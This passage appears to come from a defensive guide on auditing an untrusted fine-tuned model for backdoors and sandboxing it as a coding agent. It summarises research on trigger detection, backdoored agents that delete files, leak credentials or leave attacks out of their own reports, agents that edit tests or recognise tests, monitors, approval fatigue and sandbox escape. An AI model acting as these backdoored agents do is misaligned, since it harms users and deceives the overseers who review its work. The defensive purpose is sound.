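These calculations use the same starting chance of 1 in 1,000 and assume no false alarms. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, but the table shows that the figure of 1 in 8,000 applies only to backdoors like Microsoft's test case. A trigger based on the length of a conversation contains no words for the scanner to recover, and a backdoor edited directly into the weights may leave no poisoned examples for the model to repeat. The scanner would probably miss both, so a clean result would barely lower the chance that a model contains either one.

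### Looking for unusual internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a different method, activation-matched finetuning, which doesn't require the model to have memorised anything. It compares activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next:

1. Choose a trusted model, preferably from the same family as the suspect one.
2. Run the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
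3. Train a copy of the trusted model to produce the same activations on those prompts.
4. Run both models on a broad set of new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.

The trained copy learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour. It can't learn the hidden behaviour if the training prompts never set it off, so the two models should differ most on prompts that are close to the trigger. For a prompt `x`, the basic score adds up the differences across all layers:

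```
s(x) = sum over layers l of ‖ h_l(copy, x) − h_l(suspect, x) ‖
```

Here `h_l` is the list of activations at layer `l`, and the double bars give the size of the difference. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists, and it usually worked better.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. For the Voldemort model, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average. Those questions did not set off the backdoor, but their high score pointed to the subject of the trigger. An auditor could therefore get close to a trigger without guessing it exactly.

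The paper scores each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. Rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The method also worked well on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. It did much worse on political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

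These results are promising but probably overstate how well the method would work in a real audit. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a real auditor might not think of the right subject. The method also only ranks the groups, so one will come first even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether that means anything. The method is unlikely to reveal a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects.

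The results also depend on the choice of trusted model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to audit two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. The researcher in the example knows the fine-tune's official base model, which is a good starting point. But training all the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model usually takes more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory, so this test is better suited to a cluster, which would need the same isolation as the workstation.

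### A scanner that cleared no models

Another scanner labels models as backdoored, suspicious or clean. It inserts rare tokens into prompts, looks for unusual activations, and searches the replies for requests to run programs or download files, without carrying out those requests. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, evaluated the scanner on 22 models, five of which had altered weights.

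| Actual state of the model | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered (5 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 models) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner was right all four times it labelled a model "backdoored". But it labelled every other model suspicious, including all 17 clean ones, so researchers could not use it to confirm that a model was safe. The altered model it failed to identify was a GGUF version connected with Ollama, which suggests that a test on one format may not apply to another.

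Even the four correct verdicts are weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on new models, because Tanveer refined its rules on these same models. Some of the altered models were also different packages of related models, so they were not five independent tests.

### Adapters

Many fine-tunes come as adapters, small files of add-on weights for an existing base model. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

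```
y = W·h + (α/r)·B·A·h
```

`W` is a matrix from the base model, `h` is its input and `y` is its output. `A` and `B` are the adapter's matrices, `r` is their narrow dimension, and `α` controls the size of the change. If `W` is 4096 by 4096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With `r` set to 8, `A` and `B` together contain only 65,536.

Because the adapter is separate from the base model, a defender can observe its effect on each prompt. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and colleagues (2026) found that triggers caused sudden peaks in the output of the adapter's `A` matrix, concentrated on a few tokens. Their tool scores these peaks with the formula `s = M × log(1 + M/m)`, where `M` is the largest activation in the prompt and `m` is the average. If the average is 1, a peak of 2 scores about 2.2 and a peak of 6 scores about 11.7.

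LoRAScan measures an adapter's normal activity on 40 ordinary prompts. It then monitors the 5% of places in the adapter where activity varied least, and rejects any prompt that produces unusually large peaks there. This is meant to stop a backdoor's trigger from reaching the model, so somebody could keep using an adapter they did not fully trust. It doesn't determine whether the adapter has a backdoor.

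Across 75 backdoored adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the prompts with triggers and let through 96.59% of the clean ones. The 3.41% false-positive rate may be tolerable in a chat, but false positives accumulate when an agent sends many prompts. If an agent sends the model 50 harmless prompts during a task, and each has an independent 3.41% chance of rejection, LoRAScan has an 82% chance of rejecting at least one.

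*TokenScanner* (2026) checks whole adapters for backdoors before use, but only for image-generating models. It detected 96.55% of backdoored adapters, with a false-positive rate of 10.95%.

LoRAScan needs a trusted base model and a separate adapter. The fine-tune in the example is a complete 18-gigabyte checkpoint, so LoRAScan can't inspect it. If the publisher also offers an adapter, the researcher could download that instead and apply it to the official base model. Any hidden behaviour the fine-tune adds would then have to come from the adapter.

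Obidov and colleagues also tested whether compression removes a backdoor, and it mostly did not. After quantisation, the backdoors that caused refusals or negative comments still worked on every triggered prompt. Backdoors that bypassed safety training worked on 82% to 88% of triggered prompts, about the same as before.

### Comparing the weights with the base model

As a simple comparison, researchers can subtract the official base model's weights from the fine-tune's, one tensor at a time. This doesn't require running either model or having a GPU. If the publisher claims to have trained only certain layers, a change anywhere else needs an explanation.

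In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for hidden triggers by measuring how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes affected each token in the vocabulary. On its own, the measurement was nearly useless, because harmless fine-tunes of the same model tended to affect the same tokens. The rankings of the full vocabulary from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

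Khilar therefore compared each suspect model with several clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

```
z(token) = (score in suspect model − average score in clean models)
           / standard deviation in clean models
```

Suppose a token scores 9 in the suspect model, while the clean models average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its `z` is 8, far outside the normal range. Khilar tested this correction on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger every time. One of those models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

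The test needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, which the researcher may be able to find if the base model is popular. The main results come from models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and there is no evidence yet that the method works on a model with 9 billion. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knew about the test could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. For now, a suspicious token is worth trying in prompts, but a normal result is no reason to trust the model.

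### Comparing the outputs with the base model

As an alternative to Microsoft's scanner, Sun and colleagues propose a method that needs only the outputs of the fine-tune and its base model. For each of 141 tasks, it gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. It then picks the three tasks on which the models disagree most, collects 90 replies per task from each model, and looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tune's replies but in none of the base model's.

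Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a model close in size to the example fine-tune. The method identified the correct task for 56 of them. It did better on stronger attacks, identifying 45 of the 53 models that produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of their replies. It flagged one of 30 clean fine-tunes, because the phrase "make sure" kept appearing in its summaries.

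The comparison with the base model was essential for avoiding false alarms. When Sun and colleagues tested only the word search part of the method, with the comparison in place, it raised no false alarms in 430 checks of clean models. When they removed the comparison, it raised 96, because many harmless phrases are common in a particular task.

The method's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the attacker's task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A researcher can't test every task, but they can test the ones they plan to use the model for, where a hidden behaviour would do them the most harm.

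### A practical test for the example fine-tune

A version of this comparison that fits on one workstation would go as follows:

1. Collect about 300 prompts from the planned work. For a coding agent, they should include real programming tasks, long conversations, and ordinary error messages from tools. Some should mention the people, organisations and subjects in the project.
2. Run the official base model and the fine-tune on the same prompts, with the same chat template and settings. Save any tool requests as text without carrying them out.
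3. Search the fine-tune's replies for web addresses, terminal commands and software packages that are missing from the base model's replies. Then read the replies that differ most.
4. Compress the official base model in the same way as the fine-tune's GGUF file, and repeat the test with both compressed models in the runtime that the agent will use.

If each reply is about 300 tokens long and the workstation generates 50 tokens a second, the 300 prompts take about half an hour per model. The whole test would take about two hours of computing, plus time to read the results.

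The fourth step is for models like those in *Mind the Gap*, which misbehaved only after compression. Compressing the base model as well shows how much of the change comes from ordinary rounding. Rounding also changes the wording of many harmless replies, so the researcher should compare how often each model refuses a request or writes insecure code, rather than whether their replies match exactly.

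Most differences will be harmless, since fine-tuning is meant to change a model's replies. Fine-tuning a model for medical questions should change its answers to those questions, but there is no obvious reason for it to change which software package the model recommends. If a reply looks suspicious, the researcher can remove parts of the prompt one at a time to find out what causes it. If a particular name or phrase reliably produces a harmful command, they should stop using the model, report it to the hub and keep the evidence.

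If none of the 300 replies is harmful, the test rules out only behaviours that would appear in replies to more than about 1% of similar prompts. A rarer trigger could easily be missing from the test, and an agent may later read it in a web page or file that somebody else wrote. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, which weakens evidence from their replies.

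## Giving the model tools

If a coding agent encounters a trigger that earlier tests missed, the damage depends largely on which actions the agent program lets the model take.

### From a request to an action

A tool is a named function that the agent program offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a command. The model still produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the details:

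```
{"tool": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "pytest tests/"}}
```

The agent program handles such requests in a loop:

1. It gives the model a context, which contains the instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far.
2. The model writes either a final message or a tool call.
3. The program parses the call, checking that the tool exists and that the details have the right form.
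4. A rule, a second model or a person approves or refuses the call.
5. The tool carries out an approved call, with whatever permissions its own process has.
6. The program adds the result to the context and returns to step 2.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write the core of this loop as three equations:

```
a_k     = f_θ(c_k)
o_k     = E(a_k)
c_{k+1} = c_k ⊕ (a_k, o_k)
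```

Here `c_k` is the context at step `k`, `f_θ` is the model, and `a_k` is the message or call it writes. `E` is the software that carries out a call, and `o_k` is the result. The model's weights determine only the first line. Any effect on the machine occurs in the second line, when `E` carries out the call. The third line adds the call and its result to the context, which is how a trigger in a file reaches the model.

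Tanveer points out that a correctly formatted request is not yet an action. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes a call to upload the researcher's SSH keys. If the program has no tool that can run commands or send data, it rejects the call as invalid. If it has one, an approval rule can refuse the upload. If the rule misses it, the upload still fails if the tool is running on a machine with no keys or no network connection. The approval stage works only if a person or program recognises the request as harmful, but a missing key or network connection stops the theft even if nobody notices the attempt.

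### What backdoored agents did in tests

Syros and colleagues ran the published test closest to the running example. They put backdoors into two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and used them as coding agents on five open-source projects for ordinary tasks such as describing how a project organised its tests. The trigger was a short string in a file's name or contents, so the agent came across it while working and the user never typed it. Depending on the version, the model then deleted the project folder, changed a shell settings file to leak every later command, or opened the machine to remote control.

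When the training data was heavily poisoned, these attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of the runs in which the agent encountered the trigger. Five of the six models never attacked without the trigger, and the sixth did so in 5% of runs. Further training on harmless coding tasks restored much of the ability lost to the poisoning, and one 4-billion-parameter model then attacked 96.2% of the time. That model scored 35.6% on one coding benchmark (the clean original scored 31.0%) and 40.9% on another (the original scored 42.9%).

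The agent program made a large difference. Syros and colleagues had prepared the poisoned examples with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then ran the same two models in two other programs without changing them:

| Agent program | Attack success, 4B model | Attack success, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Codex expects commands in a different form, which probably explains its lower rates. An attacker can also make the available tools part of the trigger. Syros and colleagues trained two more models to attack only when Claude Code offered a particular scheduling tool. The attacks succeeded 62.8% and 95.0% of the time with the tool present, but never without it or in Pi. A researcher who tests a model with fewer tools than it will have in real use could miss such a backdoor.

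A backdoored agent's summary of its own work can leave out the attack. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The models did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, usually alongside the tool call the user needed. At the standard setting, none of their replies mentioned the upload. Both original models mentioned it over 90% of the time when the same call and its result were in their context, so the training caused the omission.

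The same study tested a monitor that checks each call before it runs. A small classifier screens every call, and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones in the context of the conversation. The recommended version caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. For an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day, that is three or four false alarms, compared with about 33 from the classifier alone. But every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, so the result shows only that the monitor consistently detects one attack.

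Other run-time filters have done much worse. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) backdoored agents that handled retail customers or browsed websites, and the agents leaked user data in over 80% of triggered tasks. One experiment tested two filters. The retail agent leaked data every time, whether or not a filter was used. The web agent leaked data 91.7% of the time without a filter, 84.6% with one filter and 92.7% with the other. The agents leaked data through the kinds of tools they might legitimately use, which probably made the leaks harder to recognise than an upload of credentials to an unfamiliar address.

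Poisoned web text can also produce a backdoored agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch on web text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn it into a command-line agent. For 92.7% of requests containing a folder path with a certain company's name, the model wrote a command to download and run a script in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the figure was 10.5%.

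Those percentages are similar to the ones from the coding agents but measure something different. A model with about an 8% chance of attacking on each attempt would have a 92.7% chance of attacking at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues also counted the commands the model wrote, not their effects on a machine.

### How much the damage depends on permissions

In the coding-agent tests, the agents had the permissions the attacks needed. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, sets out the conditions for a leak as a formula:

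```
S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R
```

A leak requires five conditions: the agent has access to a secret (`S`), something activates the trigger (`T`), the agent has authority to act (`A`), a permitted way out exists (`E`), and somebody can receive the data (`R`). The symbol `∧` means "and", so removing any one condition prevents the leak. The researcher can't do much about `T` or `R`, because the publisher may have chosen both, but can decide `S`, `A` and `E` without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

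Matsuoka's main concern is a larger scenario, in which a dormant rule reaches many agents and later makes them destroy data. A review of public evidence up to 5 August 2026 found incidents involving parts of this scenario but none involving all of it. That is weak reassurance for one workstation, where a single deleted folder or stolen key can cause serious harm.

The permissions below run from least to most risky. Each level includes the risks of the ones above it.

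| Permission | Worst likely result | Evidence to want first |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The researcher believes a false answer or pastes a harmful command | Clean file checks and a working container |
| Reading chosen files | The model misreports the files, or its reply leaks their contents when a chat page displays it | A comparison with the base model on similar files, and a display that loads nothing from the internet |
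| Writing to a copy | Harmful code enters the project and runs later | An untouched original, and a reviewer who understands the code |
| Running commands offline | The agent destroys the copy, fakes test results or escapes through a sandbox flaw | A test showing that the agent's tools can't reach the host, the internet or any credentials |
| Limited network | Everything the agent can read leaves through a permitted address | Complete logs from offline runs, and a copy with nothing confidential in it |
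| Real accounts | The agent deletes shared data, publishes private work or acts under the researcher's name | More than anyone can currently provide for a stranger's model |

The last row is a judgement, but the measurements support it. A backdoored agent can do its assigned work and attack only when it encounters a particular tool or date, so a trial period on a copy would not show that the agent is safe. If a task needs a real account, the agent can prepare the change and the researcher can make it.

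### How well people review approval requests

Many agent programs ask the user to approve each command, which lets them refuse anything suspicious. This safeguard weakens as people get used to approving, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Each tester saw one approval request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

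Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining why it had made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. But real users approve 97% of requests, so the testers' habits were probably not very unusual.

The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both safeguards would still have let through 110 of the 1,053 (10.4%). The commands in this test were obviously dangerous. In a separate test, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to find its weaknesses, even after Anthropic had improved it. Neither test used a backdoored local model.

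Asking the researcher to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to run a command. This suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice an attack, because they may reject a plan when they dislike the design. For the example fine-tune, the researcher can let the agent run commands freely inside a machine it is allowed to destroy, and review only the plan and the finished changes.

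### Setting up the fine-tune as a coding agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models, which includes sandboxes for agents. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect keeps the model separate from the place where tool calls run. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends each command into it. This suits an untrusted model because the agent's commands run on a machine that has neither the weights nor the GPU.

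The toolkit separates three kinds of limit: which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the model can reach over the network. It has plugins for Docker containers, Kubernetes clusters and Proxmox virtual machines, and UK AISI recommends Proxmox for high-risk tests. AISI's list of extensions also includes one that runs Claude Code and Codex within Inspect, and another that controls individual commands and file access.

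A researcher with one workstation can leave the model in its existing container and put everything else in a disposable virtual machine:

1. Export the project with `git archive`. This copies the committed files but leaves out the version history and untracked files such as `.env`, where people often keep keys. Search the copy for secrets anyway, and replace the unpublished dataset with a few invented rows in the same format.
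2. Create a virtual machine with no shared folders and no stored credentials. Install Inspect, Docker and the software packages that the project needs. Then cut off the internet, leaving only a private connection to the model's port, and save a snapshot.
3. Copy the project into a Docker container inside the virtual machine, and have Inspect run all tool calls there. Give this container no network at all. Check from inside it that the internet, the host and the model's port are out of reach.
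4. Offer only the tools that the task requires, in the same agent program and with the same tool list as in the earlier tests.
5. Put a fake key in the container's home folder. No coding task should need it, so the researcher should stop the run if the agent opens it.
6. Ask for a plan, read it, and let the agent work. When it finishes, take out only a text file listing the changed lines. Delete the container and restore the snapshot.

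Inspect is better kept in the virtual machine than on the host, because it handles text from an untrusted model and UK AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day attack Inspect's own code. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* warns that more capable agents could find and exploit flaws in their sandboxes. A 9-billion-parameter model may not be able to find a new flaw, but a publisher could train it to use one that somebody else had found. An agent that broke out of the Docker container would still be inside the disposable virtual machine.

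This setup would limit all three attacks from Syros and colleagues' tests. If the model deleted the project folder, the researcher would lose only a copy and perhaps an hour's work. The altered shell settings would disappear with the container and could not send anything out before then. Remote control would fail because nobody outside could connect.

#### If the agent needs the internet

Some tasks require new software packages or online documentation. It is safest for the researcher to download these and copy them in. If that is impractical, a proxy (a program that passes on network requests) can allow a short list of addresses and block the rest. The best address to allow is a read-only copy of a package library on a machine that the lab controls. General-purpose sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face are poor choices because an agent with an account token could upload data there, as the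 malware JFrog found did. The proxy should also look up the addresses itself, since Matsuoka lists address lookups as a possible way to smuggle data out.

#### Keeping a log

The log should record every request the model writes, whether it was allowed or refused, the exact command and its output. It should also include any reasoning the model writes out. The backdoored coding agents that Syros and colleagues tested mentioned the trigger in their reasoning before they attacked, although the paper cites other models whose reasoning looked harmless throughout.

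The host should record the virtual machine's network traffic separately and store copies of all logs where the agent can't change them, because the agent's own log may not show an attack. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) describes a February 2026 demonstration in which Mitiga Labs published a Skill, an add-on for coding agents, disguised as a testing tool. The Skill sent a project's entire code to an outside server after four user interactions and left the audit log empty.

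Before each task, the researcher can write down which folders the agent should read and which addresses, if any, it should contact. Comparing the log with this list makes an unexpected entry much easier to spot among several hundred ordinary ones.

#### Reviewing the changes

Before running or installing anything, the researcher should read the changed lines on the host as plain text. Installation scripts, test settings, editor settings and the instructions for automated builds deserve particular attention because other programs run them automatically. If the task was to fix a plotting function, a change to any of these files needs an explanation. So does a new software package, since installing it can run somebody else's code.

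An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass by editing them instead of fixing the code, so the researcher should keep the original tests outside the sandbox and run them on the changed code in a fresh container.

### Code, data and mistakes that still get out

The disposable machine protects the workstation while the agent works, but the researcher wants to keep the result. Any harmful code the researcher accepts from the agent may later run on the workstation or the cluster with full permissions.

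Harmful code can look like ordinary carelessness. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) gave poisoned benchmarks to coding agents that improve themselves by changing their own code. One benchmark made the agents load settings files with functions such as `unsafe_load`, although `safe_load` was sufficient. `unsafe_load` can let a settings file run code, much as a pickle file can. In another experiment, the best-scoring agent put a backdoor into 12 of 30 later solutions. Only one of two runs with that model and agent system produced a tool that wrote backdoored code, and the poison was in the benchmarks rather than the weights. The results show that agents can carry harmful code over into new work, but not how often an ordinary fine-tuned model would write it.

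Labelling every change the agent makes lets researchers find them all if someone later discovers a backdoor in the model. Running accepted code without credentials for the first few days also helps, though a delayed attack could start after that period.

A list of permitted addresses does not stop data from leaving through an address on the list. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) backdoored three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. When a user's question contained certain ordinary words from a field such as medicine or livestreaming, the model looked up stored information about the user and sent it out in a request that looked like a search. This worked on more than 94% of triggered questions for every model and field. The filters in the test checked search results but not outgoing requests.

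Zhang and Pei suggest limiting the amount of data in each request, flagging long unreadable strings, and not letting one agent both read private data and contact outside servers. They did not test these measures. An agent could still send a secret a few characters at a time, such as in the names of the packages it requests. It could also hide data in a test file, which the researcher would publish along with the code. Keeping the unpublished dataset off the agent's machine protects it from all of these methods.

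Reviewers will still miss some mistakes. Anthropic's experiment tested single commands, so it doesn't measure how well people review code, but a tired reader facing 2,000 changed lines is unlikely to do much better. Asking the agent for one small change at a time makes each review shorter. A second person should also read any code that will run on the lab's cluster, preferably someone who hasn't spent the day watching the agent succeed.
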